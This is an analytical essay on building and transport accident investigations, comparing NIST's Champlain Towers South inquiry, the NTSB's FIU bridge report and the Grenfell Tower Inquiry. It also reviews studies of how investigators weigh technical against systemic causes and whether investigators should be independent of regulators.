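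In technical findings released in June 2026, the team concluded that the failure had most likely begun about three weeks before the collapse, at the top of a garage column (NIST, 2026). The pool deck was a concrete slab that rested directly on its columns. An overloaded slab of this kind can crack around a column until the column seems to punch through it, which engineers call a punching shear failure. After the first slab-column connection failed, the surrounding slab held, but the neighbouring columns carried extra load. A second connection failed in mid-June.

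On June 24 the failure spread through the deck. The slab came off its supporting wall on the south side, then tore away from the tower on the north side and damaged two joints there that each supported 13 storeys. The joints' concrete had a lower design strength than the columns above and below, and most of each joint lacked the steel ties that stop a column's vertical bars from buckling. The joints held for several minutes and then gave way. The middle of the tower came down and pulled the east part down after it.

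Most of the weakness was there from the start. A structural design firm hired by NIST checked the original design and found that some places had less than half the strength the building code then required. The builders weakened the slab further by setting its top steel bars about 2 inches below the surface instead of three-quarters of an inch, and by running two bars in each direction over some columns where the drawings showed four. Heavy planters that weren't in the drawings then added weight to the deck, as did sand and paving from a renovation in the 1990s. Corrosion probably removed the remaining margin of safety.

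The evidence behind this account is strong. The team examined about two dozen ways the collapse could have begun. At the team's request, a university built eight full-scale copies of the deck's connections, using stone believed to come from the original source, and corroded the steel in some of them with salt water and an electric current. Tests on two copies of the tower joint, each loaded with 650,000 pounds, reproduced the column's drop. The team also ruled out a widely suspected cause, pile-driving for a building next door, because the vibrations residents felt were too weak to damage the deck.

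NIST reported much less about the organisations involved with the building. It found no records showing whether the design engineer had approved the builders' changes or whether inspectors had noticed them. It established that corrosion was evident more than 25 years before the collapse and that leaks and rust stains continued after the repairs of 1996 and 1997. The June findings don't explain how the authorities came to approve such a weak design, what local inspectors did over the following 40 years, or why the owners left the deck in that condition.

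The effect of NIST's mandate is clearest in how it treated the warning signs. Three weeks before the collapse, a gate beside the deck jammed because one side had sunk, and a planter wall cracked. A week before, the gate had dropped by about an inch and water was running down all four faces of a column. On the last day, a planter had come away from the deck, and a leak in the garage grew from a drip to a stream. NIST used these signs to work out which connection failed and when. It did not examine who had heard about them, or who could have closed the garage and evacuated the building. NCSTAC evidently noticed this omission, because it recommended that the final report discuss why people might have overlooked such signs or failed to act on them.

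Other, less reliable sources fill in some of this. Greg Batista, an engineer called in about a leaking planter in 2017, told FOX 13 News' *Surfside condo collapse* that he had warned of a structural problem at the time. According to WLRN's *Five years after the Surfside condo collapse, killing 98, what's changed?* (2026), the first lawsuit accused the condominium board of ignoring warnings and deferring repairs. The lawyers then brought other companies into the case, including the security firm whose guard was on duty when the alarm should have sounded. A year after the collapse, more than 30 defendants contributed to a settlement without admitting wrongdoing. The victims' families received over $1 billion, but no trial tested these accounts. As of June 2026, nobody had faced criminal responsibility.

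Florida also passed laws to address systemic causes four years before NIST published even the technical ones. In 2022 the legislature required condominium associations to hold enough money in reserve for major repairs, and the state now requires structural inspections once a building reaches 30 years, or 25 near the coast. Some owners then faced large bills for years of postponed maintenance, and WTOP News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026) notes that a later law gave associations more flexibility over the costs.

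The final report may go further. *Summary of the Champlain Towers South NCST Investigation Progress* (Mitrani-Reiser and Bell, 2025) lists code enforcement, special inspection, maintenance, records retention and recertification of old buildings as possible topics for recommendations. NIST (2025) reported that Judith Mitrani-Reiser, who leads the investigation with Glenn Bell, has also spoken of "flaws in our systems". But a recommendation on code enforcement will be less persuasive if the team never established how enforcement failed at this building. A city can reply that its own inspectors would have caught the defect, and the report will have no evidence to contradict that claim.

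NIST's technical findings on the Champlain Towers collapse took almost exactly five years. Covid-19 slowed the early work, and ENR's *NIST Report on Champlain Towers Collapse Delayed to 2026* attributes a later delay of six to seven months to interviews, access to public records, staffing and the complexity of the tests. The investigation spent about $5.76 million in fiscal 2025. NIST had expected to finish in 2026, but in June it said only that the report and recommendations would come later.

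### The Florida International University bridge

Three years earlier, on March 15, 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University, in the same county, collapsed onto a road with traffic on it. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The Construction Safety Team Act covers only buildings, although The Lobby News' *H.R. 4143* describes a 2023 House bill that would extend it to other structures. The NTSB investigated the collapse under its highway powers and adopted its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), 19 months after the accident.

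The main span was a 950-ton concrete truss, 174 feet long, that carried its load through a frame of diagonal and vertical members. At its north end, the last diagonal and the last vertical met the deck at a single joint. The diagonal pushed outwards as well as down, so the joint had to resist sliding along the deck. FIGG Bridge Engineers, the design firm, underestimated the load on the joint and overestimated its strength. The bridge had only one line of truss members, so nothing else could carry the load if the joint failed.

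The joint cracked before the builders moved the span over the road, and the cracks grew afterwards. FIGG's lead engineer judged they were not a safety problem and planned to tighten the steel rods inside the diagonal. Workers were tightening the rods above moving traffic when the joint blew out.

The Board tested an alternative explanation that would have shifted some of the blame from the designer to the builder. The builder had left the concrete at the joint smoother than the state's standard required, which made it less resistant to sliding. The Board found that the joint would have been too weak even with a properly roughened surface. This technical finding kept the investigation from pursuing the wrong organisation, as the one about the transponder did in the Washington collision.

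Florida required an independent firm to check the design. Louis Berger did the check but missed the errors, having not analysed the bridge at the construction stages when the joint was most exposed. Informed Infrastructure's *Load, Capacity Calculation Errors, Inadequate Peer Review Led to Pedestrian Bridge Collapse* reports that Louis Berger lacked the state transport department's qualification for such reviews, and that the department should have verified this as part of its oversight. Construction Business Owner's *Load, Capacity Calculation Errors, Inadequate Peer Review Led to Pedestrian Bridge Collapse* (2019) reports that no independent engineer reviewed the plan to tighten the rods either.

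The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause, and listed the inadequate peer review and the engineer's failure to recognise what the cracks meant as contributing factors. It also found that the builder, the designer, the inspection firm, the university and the state transport department had all failed to stop work and get the road closed once the cracking became unacceptable. Closing the road would have saved the five people who died in their vehicles.

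The Board considered the weak joint, the people who should have caught the error, the agency that should have checked those people, and the decision to leave the road open. Of its 11 recommendations, five went to the state transport department, three to the association of state highway officials, two to FIGG and one to the federal highway regulator.

The case closely resembles Surfside. In both, the design was far too weak, a later check missed this, and people saw the concrete failing but left others underneath it. The NTSB faulted organisations for mishandling the warning given by the visible cracks, whereas NIST has so far treated Surfside's cracks as evidence of the sequence of failure.

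The wording of the mandate doesn't explain all of this difference. The bridge's designers and builders were still in business, and their emails and meeting notes were days or weeks old. At Surfside, the original companies had closed long before, and the collapse had destroyed some of the evidence. An investigator with the NTSB's mandate would have struggled to find out who had approved a slab around 1980. But witnesses to decisions made in the last few years before the collapse were available, since NIST interviewed people familiar with the building.

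The NTSB does not always emphasize the same kind of cause. In the bridge report, it put an engineering firm's calculations first and the state's oversight much lower, but in the Washington collision it put the regulator first.

### The Grenfell Tower Inquiry

Britain had no permanent body to investigate building failures when fire broke out at Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, on June 14, 2017. Seventy-two people died. The government immediately announced a public inquiry, chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge.

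Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister decides whether to hold an inquiry, appoints the chair and sets the terms of reference. The chair can then take evidence on oath and compel people to produce documents and testify. An inquiry may not determine civil or criminal liability, but it may make findings from which readers might infer liability. In the Grenfell inquiry, the attorney general promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' oral evidence against them, after staff at several companies had asked for protection. The promise did not cover the companies themselves.

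Moore-Bick divided the inquiry into two phases. The first covered the night of the fire and the second covered the wider failures behind it, according to Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report published*. This separated the technical causes from the systemic ones, roughly as the Columbia board had done, but the two reports came nearly five years apart.

The first report appeared in October 2019. The fire had begun in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor kitchen, escaped through the window surround and reached the cladding, which contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. The cladding panels had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns fiercely. Flames reached the top of the tower in under half an hour. The Inquiry found that the cladding was the main reason the fire spread so fast. Insulation boards behind the panels probably added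 fuel.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's second report, published on September 4, 2024, explained in seven volumes and 1,700 pages how the panels had come to be on the building. A technical investigation could have stopped at recommending a ban on them. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* (2024) quotes the report's central conclusion, that the fire was the "culmination of decades of failure" by central government and others with responsibility in the construction industry. Moore-Bick called the deaths "all avoidable" when he presented the report, according to Fortune's *London's Grenfell inferno was 'culmination of decades of failure'* (2024).

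The Inquiry found that three manufacturers had deliberately misled the market, as Arquitectura Viva's *Grenfell report blames decades of government failure and 'systematic dishonesty' of companies* (2024) recounts. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had test results showing that they burned far worse when folded into the shape used at Grenfell, and it withheld these results from the British body that certified the panels. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a fire test and left them out of its description of the test. Kingspan sold its insulation for tall buildings based on a test that did not justify such general use.

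Testing and certification bodies should have caught this. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory that had become a private company, ran the tests badly and let manufacturers exploit them. The British Board of Agrément, which certified products, depended on manufacturers as customers and failed to balance that against the need for rigour. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness. Tests of foam or cladding could not have revealed it, and in both cases investigators found it by examining where the money came from.

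The findings on government rest partly on one experiment in 2001, when the Building Research Establishment tested a wall with the same kind of panel for the government and it burned violently. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. In 2013, a coroner investigating six deaths in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, asked the government to review its fire safety guidance. The department responsible had not completed the review by 2017. The Inquiry concluded that the government's campaign to cut regulation had so dominated the department's thinking that officials delayed or disregarded matters of life and death.

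The Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised the architects, the main contractor, the cladding subcontractor and the council's building inspectors. CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report* says that, within the industry, the Inquiry criticised the cladding manufacturer and the architects most harshly. Each organisation had assumed that fire safety was someone else's job. The Inquiry made 58 recommendations, including the creation of a single construction regulator.

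### Why a one-off inquiry can go deep and leave nothing behind

The Inquiry's powers were not much stronger than NIST's, but other factors helped it reach these causes. Its terms of reference named building regulations and the actions of central government, so no one could object that these were outside its scope. Its chair had no continuing relationship with the industry or the ministry, whereas NIST's engineers sit on the committees that write building standards and need those committees' cooperation to get recommendations adopted. The Inquiry also had seven years and more than £170 million. Its hearings were public, and lawyers for the bereaved and survivors could use them to confront managers with their own emails.

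Prime Minister Theresa May still limited what the Inquiry could examine. On Moore-Bick's advice, she left broad questions of social housing policy out of its terms of reference, although many survivors wanted it to address them. A government that expected embarrassment could have drawn the terms more tightly, or held no statutory inquiry at all. Combustible cladding had fed fires in British tower blocks in 1991 and 1999, and neither fire led to an inquiry on this scale. The people with the power to order such an inquiry tend to act after a catastrophe, even though the danger was already evident from smaller fires.

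Landlords and residents also waited seven years for the Inquiry's full explanation, while thousands of people lived in buildings with similar walls. The Inquiry slowed the criminal case too. In 2024 the police, who were investigating 19 organisations and 58 individuals, said they needed time to study the final report and that no charges would come before late 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*.

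The most lasting drawback of an inquiry is that it ends. Once the chair has delivered the report and the minister has accepted that the work is complete, the staff leave and nobody has the authority to check what recipients do about the recommendations. In February 2025 the government said it accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle, but it assesses its own progress, even though it was also a subject of the report. After its earlier phase, the Inquiry recommended personal evacuation plans for disabled residents in 2019. Ministers decided against them in 2022, and a later government made regulations only in 2025.

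Moore-Bick tried to address this by recommending that the law require the government to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries and coroners, with the steps it has taken or its reasons for refusing. That would create a duty similar to the duty to reply in transport law, but it would not preserve the inquiry staff's expertise. After the next fire, a new team would still have to learn how to read fire-test certificates and trace a product's approval.

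The three cases differ in several ways at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one row.

| | NIST team: Champlain Towers South | NTSB: Florida bridge | Grenfell Tower Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | "Likely technical cause or causes", then recommendations on codes and practices | "Cause or probable cause" | Terms set by the prime minister, including building regulations and the actions of government |
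| Powers | Entry, records, subpoenas, sworn testimony | Entry, records, subpoenas, sworn testimony | Compulsory documents and witnesses, sworn public hearings |
| Duration | Five years to the technical findings; final report still to come in June 2026 | 19 months | 28 months to the first report, seven years to the final one |
| Systemic findings | None in the June 2026 findings on permits, local enforcement or decisions about maintenance | Unqualified peer reviewer, weak state oversight, failure of five organisations to stop work and close the road | Dishonest manufacturers, compromised testing and certification, decades of government inaction |
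| Follow-up | NIST promotes adoption and reports to Congress, but can't require a reply | The Board tracks and grades each response | The Inquiry has ended; the government reports on its own progress |

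## Do broad mandates lead investigators to systemic causes?

The Florida bridge and Champlain Towers cases suggest that a looser mandate lets investigators reach systemic causes, but two collapses are too few to show how often they do so. Several researchers have counted the causes in large numbers of investigation reports, and their figures indicate that a broad mandate allows systemic findings but doesn't reliably produce them.

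### Three Scandinavian rail boards

Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, read 35 railway reports that three national boards issued in 2008 and 2009. They picked out every sentence in the reports' analysis sections that described a factor necessary for the accident but insufficient by itself, and assigned each sentence to one of three levels. The micro level covers equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff, so it corresponds to technical causes. Systemic causes fall into the meso level (company management) and the macro level (regulators, industry associations and government). A second coder who coded a third of the reports picked out 80% of the same sentences and put 96% of those at the same level.

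| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents it investigates | Transport, military, mining, nuclear, chemical | Air, rail, road, sea | Air, rail |
| Staff | 22 | 40 | 14 |
| Rail reports studied | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average length in pages | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Equipment, physical processes and staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
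| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The percentages are similar, but multiplying them by the total number of causes gives roughly 21 systemic causes per report for Board A, 10 for Board B and 4 for Board C. Board A's readers therefore learned far more about management, mainly because its reports contained more on every subject. Even Board A's reports had only about three sentences each on regulators and government.

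Board A's mandate was the broadest only in that it covered more kinds of accident. All three boards had the same preventive purpose, so the study can't isolate the effect of a mandate that specifies technical causes, as NIST's does. It does show that boards with a general preventive purpose gave systemic causes less than a third of their attention.

Cedergren and Petersen's *Learning from accident investigations*, an earlier version of the study, names the countries as Sweden, Norway and Denmark. Sweden's board, the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, also investigated a hospital death. In October 2010, doctors moved a patient recovering from heart-valve surgery to another intensive care unit overnight because the first unit was running short of beds. A nurse there later found the patient lifeless. The hospital and the health regulator also investigated the death, and *One event, three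 investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares the three reports.

The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages. The Authority took 33 months, consulted specialists in behavioural science, medicine and medical technology, and wrote 81 pages. Each identified four causes, mostly the same ones, such as a poor handover and staff's difficulties with the heart monitor. All of them arose inside the hospital, in the six hours or so between the transfer and the death. The regulator's report called bed shortages a recurring problem in such departments, but none of the investigators examined why. The Authority had taken the case on its own initiative and had plenty of time, so a lack of independence or time doesn't explain its narrow findings. Unfamiliarity with medical cases might, since Wrigstad and colleagues knew of no other that the Authority had investigated.

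### American and Canadian reports

Counts from North America look very different. In Johnson and Holloway's *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, two analysts separately classified the causes and contributing factors in 22 NTSB marine reports and 160 from Canada's Transportation Safety Board, all issued between 1996 and 2006. Each analyst devised categories while reading, and the two then combined them into a few broad groups. Johnson and Holloway had earlier done the same for major aviation accidents.

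| Share of causes and contributing factors | US aviation (26 reports) | US marine (22) | Canadian aviation (27) | Canadian marine (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational, including regulators | 48% | 53% | 22% | 12–15% |
| Individual error | 37% | 27% | 50% | 50–51% |
| Equipment and design | 12% | 17% | 20% | 18–21% |

The figures for Canadian ships depend on how maintenance and operations are classified. Johnson and Holloway write that they counted both as organisational, but they evidently didn't do so in their charts. If both are included, their counts give an organisational share of 28% for one analyst and 22% for the other, which narrows the gap between the countries but doesn't close it.

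Part of the difference between the American and Canadian figures comes from the choice of accidents. The American sample contains only the NTSB's major reports, not its shorter accident briefs, whereas the Canadian one includes many small charter boats and owner-operated vessels. When the owner operates the vessel, there is no separate management to investigate. The American figures therefore cover only the NTSB's most serious cases, which are a small part of its workload.

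The American counts don't contradict the Scandinavian ones, because Johnson and Holloway counted formal conclusions, while Cedergren and Petersen counted every causal sentence in the analysis. A board can spend most of its analysis on equipment and the actions of staff and still conclude that management was at fault. The American counts do refute the common complaint that investigators usually ignore organisations or stop once they find someone to blame.

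Investigators still tend to treat regulatory failures as secondary. Holloway and Johnson (2004) found that US aviation reports were more likely to list wider systemic issues as contributing factors than as primary causes. In the marine reports, one analyst counted regulatory failures 4 times among the probable causes and 15 times among the contributing factors, and the other counted 7 and 9. The NTSB's probable cause for the Washington collision was unusual by this standard because it named the FAA first.

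The emphasis on different causes has also shifted while the NTSB's independence stayed the same. In preliminary results for US aviation, the share of organisational causes rose between reports from 1976–84 and those from 1996–2004, but the share of human error rose again in 2004–06. In Canada's marine reports, the share of organisational causes grew from 1996 to 2004. This may be because the Canadian board had been training its investigators in James Reason's ideas. But its output of marine reports also fell from 49 a year to 4, so it may have been choosing different accidents.

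Later studies found little change. Karanikas (2015) examined 52 Dutch and 45 Australian air accident reports from 1999 to 2014 for signs of newer safety thinking, such as avoiding hindsight and looking beyond the immediate event. Individual signs appeared in 32.6% to 81.7% of the reports, with no overall change over time. *Tracing New Safety Thinking Practices in Safety Investigation Reports* (2019) extended the work to 277 reports from five aviation authorities. It found very little use of systemic accident models, and significant change since 1999 on only one measure.

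Hospitals that investigate themselves provide a rough comparison. Patient Safety Learning's *A content analysis of contributory factors reported in serious incident investigation reports* (2022) summarises a study of 126 reports from one group of English hospitals. Unsafe actions by staff appeared in 79% of the incidents and organisational factors in 47%. THIS Institute, a Cambridge research centre, similarly found that incident reports seldom mentioned anything outside the organisation, such as national standards or how hospitals buy equipment.

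### What pulls an inquiry back to the immediate fault

Evidence about the immediate fault is the easiest to get, because wreckage and witnesses are at the scene and investigators examine them first. Jens Rasmussen wrote that a search for causes usually ends when the information runs out, when investigators reach a familiar abnormality that seems a reasonable explanation, or when a cure is available. An investigation that finds a careless train driver can meet the last two conditions on its first day, since carelessness is familiar and retraining is available.

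Investigators also tend to find what they know about. The rail investigators whom Cedergren and Petersen interviewed mostly had technical or operational backgrounds, for example as train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic controllers. None of the three boards had a specialist in regulation or government. Covering several industries can help, because a larger board can afford psychologists and other specialists for its sections to share. Board B shared specialists in this way. Board C's rail and aviation sections shared a building but little else, and considered themselves too specialised to learn from each other.

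Written methods seem to matter less than one might expect. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) studied eight investigation manuals and found that all used complex but linear models of how accidents happen. It argues that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that these causes then become specific problems to fix. But Boards A and B used formal methods and Board C used none, and all three divided their attention in about the same way. Perhaps investigators without a manual make much the same assumptions as those who have one.

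Investigation bodies are also short of time and staff. None of the Scandinavian boards had more than four dedicated rail investigators, and the boards sometimes struggled to finish investigations within 12 months. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, found that they spent comparatively little time on recommendations and had little support for that work. Most thought nobody pressed them to take an investigation in a particular direction. This counts against political interference as the usual explanation for narrow findings, though many respondents worked for the organisations they investigated and may not have noticed subtler pressure.

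The need to recommend something practical also affects the analysis. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from different fields for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), and found that many inquiries stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes that someone could currently remedy. Stopping there is sensible if the aim is to get something done after one accident. Over many accidents, however, the reports leave out conditions that are hard to change, so a legislator who could change them never learns how often they recur.

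### What happens to the recommendations

Systemic recommendations are also easier to reject. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, tracked 105 railway recommendations that Sweden's accident investigation board made between 2004 and 2011, using the replies the safety regulator gave about six months after each report.

| Status after about six months | Recommendations | Share |
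|---|---|---|
| Action completed | 13 | 12% |
| Action begun | 45 | 43% |
| Action planned | 28 | 27% |
| No action: outside the recipient's role or mandate | 9 | 9% |
| No action: irrelevant or unnecessary | 10 | 10% |

The low figure for completed actions is less worrying than it looks because six months is early, and it isn't comparable with the NTSB's long-run adoption rate of about 80%. The 19 refusals are more informative. In interviews, regulators said the board sometimes asked them to do things they had no legal power to do. They also resisted making detailed checks of each company's safety management, which they saw as the company's job.

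The ten recommendations that regulators thought unnecessary came from reports that had barely examined the regulators' work. After one incident, in which carriages rolled away because staff had not secured them, the board's analysis covered the staff's unfamiliarity with the location and a gap in the infrastructure company's safety plan. The board recommended that the regulator make sure train operators' safety systems could confirm that staff were competent. The regulator replied that it already checked this. Because the report had barely looked at the regulator's work, it had no basis for explaining what was wrong with those checks.

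Investigators had made a systemic recommendation based on a mostly technical analysis. In the hospital case, the Authority likewise analysed only one night on one ward, but recommended that the regulator ensure the hospital adopted and followed a safety management system. An official at the rail regulator made the reasonable point to Cedergren that there had to be "at least a causal connection" between the event and the conclusions.

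### Hindsight and speculation

The regulator's complaint applies to systemic findings in general. Investigators can test a technical cause by loading a copy of a bridge joint until it breaks, but they can't rerun ten years of a ministry's decisions with a larger budget. Each step back from the accident adds a causal link that they have to infer from documents and memories, so uncertainty accumulates. If an investigator is 80% sure of each of four independent links, the chance that all four are right is only 41%.

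Knowing the outcome makes the inference worse. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Cedergren and Petersen raise it in defence of train drivers, whose actions often look wrong only afterwards. Managers deserve the same defence. A memo about saving money looks damning after a crash, but the manager probably wrote many like it, and nothing made this one stand out at the time.

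A systemic theory can also be too easy to confirm. Almost every large organisation has a tight budget, a late project and a procedure that staff ignore, so an investigator who looks for organisational weakness will find some. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have often left beliefs about safety unchanged because people explained the accidents in terms of what they already believed. Lundberg and his co-authors' principle therefore applies to systemic investigators as much as to other investigators.

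Wrigstad and colleagues start from the view that investigators choose causes rather than discover them, and they fault all three hospital inquiries for leaving out national policy. They suggest good questions, such as how the shortage of intensive care beds arose and in what political environment. But they offer no evidence that a different policy would have saved the patient, and an investigator would need such evidence to make that claim in a report.

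Investigators can meet much of this objection if they treat a systemic cause as a claim to be tested. In a counterfactual test, they consider whether the accident would still have happened without the condition. This works best when they split the claim into links. The NTSB's simulation of the Washington collision tested whether cockpit equipment would have given the jet's crew time to react. It is a separate link whether an earlier FAA rule would have put that equipment in the cockpit, and the evidence for it has to come from regulatory history and airlines' likely response. If a report sets out both links, a sceptic can challenge the weaker one.

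Every organisation has defects, so investigators can better judge which ones mattered by comparing the organisation that failed with similar ones that did not. Suppose that 9 in 10 companies that had an accident had cut their maintenance budgets, and that 8 in 10 companies without one had done so too. The cuts would barely distinguish the two groups. If only 3 in 10 of the companies without an accident had made cuts, the cuts would be three times as common among those that had one, and worth taking seriously. Investigators rarely have this many comparable organisations, but they can often compare two airports, two factories or the same company before and after a change.

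Such a comparison can't by itself rule out a condition as a cause of an accident, because a condition that is harmless almost everywhere else can still be necessary for one accident in combination with others. Investigators can use the counterfactual test to judge whether the condition mattered in that accident. A regulator deciding whether to impose a rule on a whole industry has more use for the comparison, which helps show whether the condition is a useful warning sign elsewhere.

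Investigators can also state how strong the evidence is for each finding. Canadian reports already partly do this. Johnson and Holloway describe separate sections for findings on causes and contributing factors, findings on risk, and other findings. The risk section can include a weak inspection regime that investigators can't tie to the accident under investigation. The Columbia board's cautious wording about the effect of schedule pressure served a similar purpose. Grading the evidence makes a report somewhat less forceful, since a company will quote the word "possible" in its reply. But it protects the well-supported findings from being dismissed along with the doubtful ones.

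### Whether systemic findings prevent more accidents

It is far from obvious that systemic remedies prevent more accidents than technical ones. The usual argument that they do is that correcting inspection rules protects every bridge inspected under them, while repairing a weld protects only one. Cedergren and Petersen make a version of this argument, but they also credit small technical improvements with major gains in aviation safety. A new component can remove a hazard from an entire fleet and keep working when the management changes.

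None of these studies tested the claim. They measured what investigators wrote, and in Cedergren's case what recipients said they had done, without assessing how thorough or effective the actions were. They also cannot show the right balance of causes, because nobody has an independent list of an accident's true causes to compare with the report. If a report attributes 72% of causes to equipment and staff, the investigators may have neglected management, or they may have had more to describe at the scene.

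A proper test would have to match technical and systemic recommendations made after similar accidents, check that recipients had carried them out, and follow the accident rate for years. Major accidents are too rare for this to work well. If one kind of disaster happens on average once in 20 years and a reform halves the rate, the chance of getting through the next 20 years without one rises from 37% to 61%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the reform had worked.

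Near misses are more common than accidents, so tracking them could show sooner whether a change worked. After the Washington collision, for example, researchers could count how often helicopters exceed the permitted altitude or come too close to an airliner, before and after each change. They would still have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer collisions, and that pilots and controllers had not become less willing to report them.

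## Should one body examine both kinds of cause, apart from the regulator?

Besides wording the mandate, a legislator who wants investigators to find systemic causes has to decide whether one body should examine both technical and systemic causes or two bodies should take one each, whether the investigator should be part of the regulator or separate from it, and whether it should cover one industry or many. Existing bodies combine these features in different ways, though people often argue for a joint mandate, independence and wide coverage as a package, usually with the NTSB in mind.

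| Body | Causes it may examine | Position | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Both | Separate from the transport department and its regulators | All transport |
| NIST construction safety team | Technical | Part of a research agency that doesn't regulate, though its engineers help write building standards | Buildings |
| UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch | Both | Separate from the rail regulator, but inside the transport department | Railways |
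| Grenfell Tower Inquiry | Both | Separate from regulators and ministries, but the prime minister set its terms | One fire |
| Dutch Safety Board | Both | Separate from regulators and ministries | Almost every industry |

Each choice needs its own argument, because evidence for one does little to support the others. The case for having one body examine both technical and systemic causes rests mainly on inquiries that examined only one kind. The argument for keeping that body independent of the regulator comes from accidents the regulator helped cause.

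### One inquiry or two

If engineers establish why a column failed and a second body later examines the owner and the inspectors, the second body has to start from the engineers' findings, and the engineers may not have collected what it needs. At Champlain Towers South, anyone investigating the owners would need to know who saw each warning sign and whom they told, which NIST did not examine. Witnesses can answer such questions well in the first weeks. Five years later, many will have forgotten, and some will be reluctant to change accounts they have sworn to in a lawsuit.

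Organisational evidence can also improve the technical work. For example, Arconic withheld fire-test results that nobody could have found in the wreckage of Grenfell. A joint body can send such results straight to its engineers, and keep one set of evidence under one set of rules for protecting witnesses. Two separate bodies each have to interview the same people and decide what they may pass to the other.

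Joint inquiries have drawbacks. An engineer who can model a concrete slab usually can't judge whether a ministry neglected its guidance, so a joint body needs both kinds of specialist, and a small one will have few of either. The report may also have to wait for the slower part of the investigation, which took years longer at Grenfell.

The best argument for a purely technical mandate is probably that investigating management could weaken the technical findings. A manufacturer's engineers may talk freely to investigators who only want to know how a joint failed. If the same investigators may also criticise the board of directors, the company has a reason to have lawyers check every answer, and the technical findings could suffer. Their reputation could suffer too, because a company that disputes the criticism of its management has an interest in discrediting the whole report.

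Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The Washington collision counts somewhat against it, since the FAA and the Army supplied evidence to an inquiry that everyone expected to examine their management. But much of that evidence came from recorders and radar, which don't depend on anyone's candour.

Investigators can reduce most of these drawbacks. They can hire specialists for a single case, publish the technical findings first, as the Grenfell inquiry did, or issue urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision. It is much harder to recover evidence that a technical team had no reason to collect. So there is a good case for having one body examine both kinds of cause, provided it doesn't hold back urgent technical findings until it has finished investigating the organisations.

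### Why the regulator should not be the investigator

A regulator could also examine both kinds of cause, and in some industries it investigates accidents itself. When two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London in October 1999, killing 31 people, Britain's national workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), both regulated rail safety and investigated rail accidents. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that this was inappropriate because an investigation might have to examine the regulator's own decisions. The government accepted his proposal for a separate body, which became the Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

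The same issue arose for buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire, when the government decided to put a new Building Safety Regulator inside the HSE. In September 2021, *Submission to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* proposed an independent Building Safety Investigation Branch instead of leaving major incidents to the HSE or to new public inquiries. Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative MP who had argued for the rail branch two decades earlier, and Nick Raynsford, a former Labour construction minister, wrote it with Keith Conradi, a former head of Britain's air accident branch, and Kevin Savage, who ran a private building inspection company.

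One reply to Cullen is that regulators seldom contribute to accidents, so a separate investigator would usually be unnecessary. Jenkin and Raynsford answer that nobody can tell which accidents a regulator contributed to until someone independent has investigated. A regulator that investigates itself may sincerely believe that its own work was irrelevant and so never examine it.

Their point has become stronger since they made it. In October 2023 the Building Safety Regulator took over building control for England's higher-risk buildings, such as residential towers of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. It now decides whether the design and construction of each one meet the regulations. If one fails, the regulator may well have approved it, which would make the regulator a participant, as the FAA was in Washington.

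The Buncefield investigation, the HSE's preferred example of a good one, shows what can go wrong. On December 11, 2005, the Buncefield oil depot north of London exploded and burned. Many people were hurt but nobody died, and the government refused demands for a public inquiry. The HSE and the Environment Agency instead set up an investigation board with an outside chairman, Lord Newton. The board had no formal powers, so it couldn't compel witnesses or seize evidence. Inspectors from the two regulators conducted the interviews, and the regulators used the same evidence to prosecute companies.

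Mike Penning, the local MP at the time, wrote in an appendix to the submission that having an outside chairman had made little difference. The HSE had been responsible for inspecting the site, an HSE official presented almost all the reports, and Newton addressed his findings to the heads of the organisations that oversaw the regulator. Penning later became the minister responsible for the HSE, and still called it a "travesty" to treat Buncefield as a model. Anyone who doubted the board's account of the regulators' work had no independent account to compare it with, though this doesn't prove that the board got the causes wrong.

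Separating the investigators from the regulator also protects what witnesses say. An HSE inspector who interviews a depot manager may also prosecute him. Jenkin and Raynsford propose a system in which the regulator would run its own parallel inquiry into responsibility, and could obtain the investigators' witness statements only through the High Court. The protection covers what witnesses tell the investigators, but does not give witnesses immunity. If investigators suspect a crime, they have to inform the police, who then gather their own evidence.

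#### The case for the regulator

The best case for leaving investigations with the regulator is that it already knows the industry and can act on what it finds. At Buncefield, a task group of regulators, companies and trade unions recommended urgent changes before the board finished its final report. It then became a permanent group that preserved what it had learned and continued to advise the government. An outside investigator has to learn how inspections work in practice and can only recommend changes.

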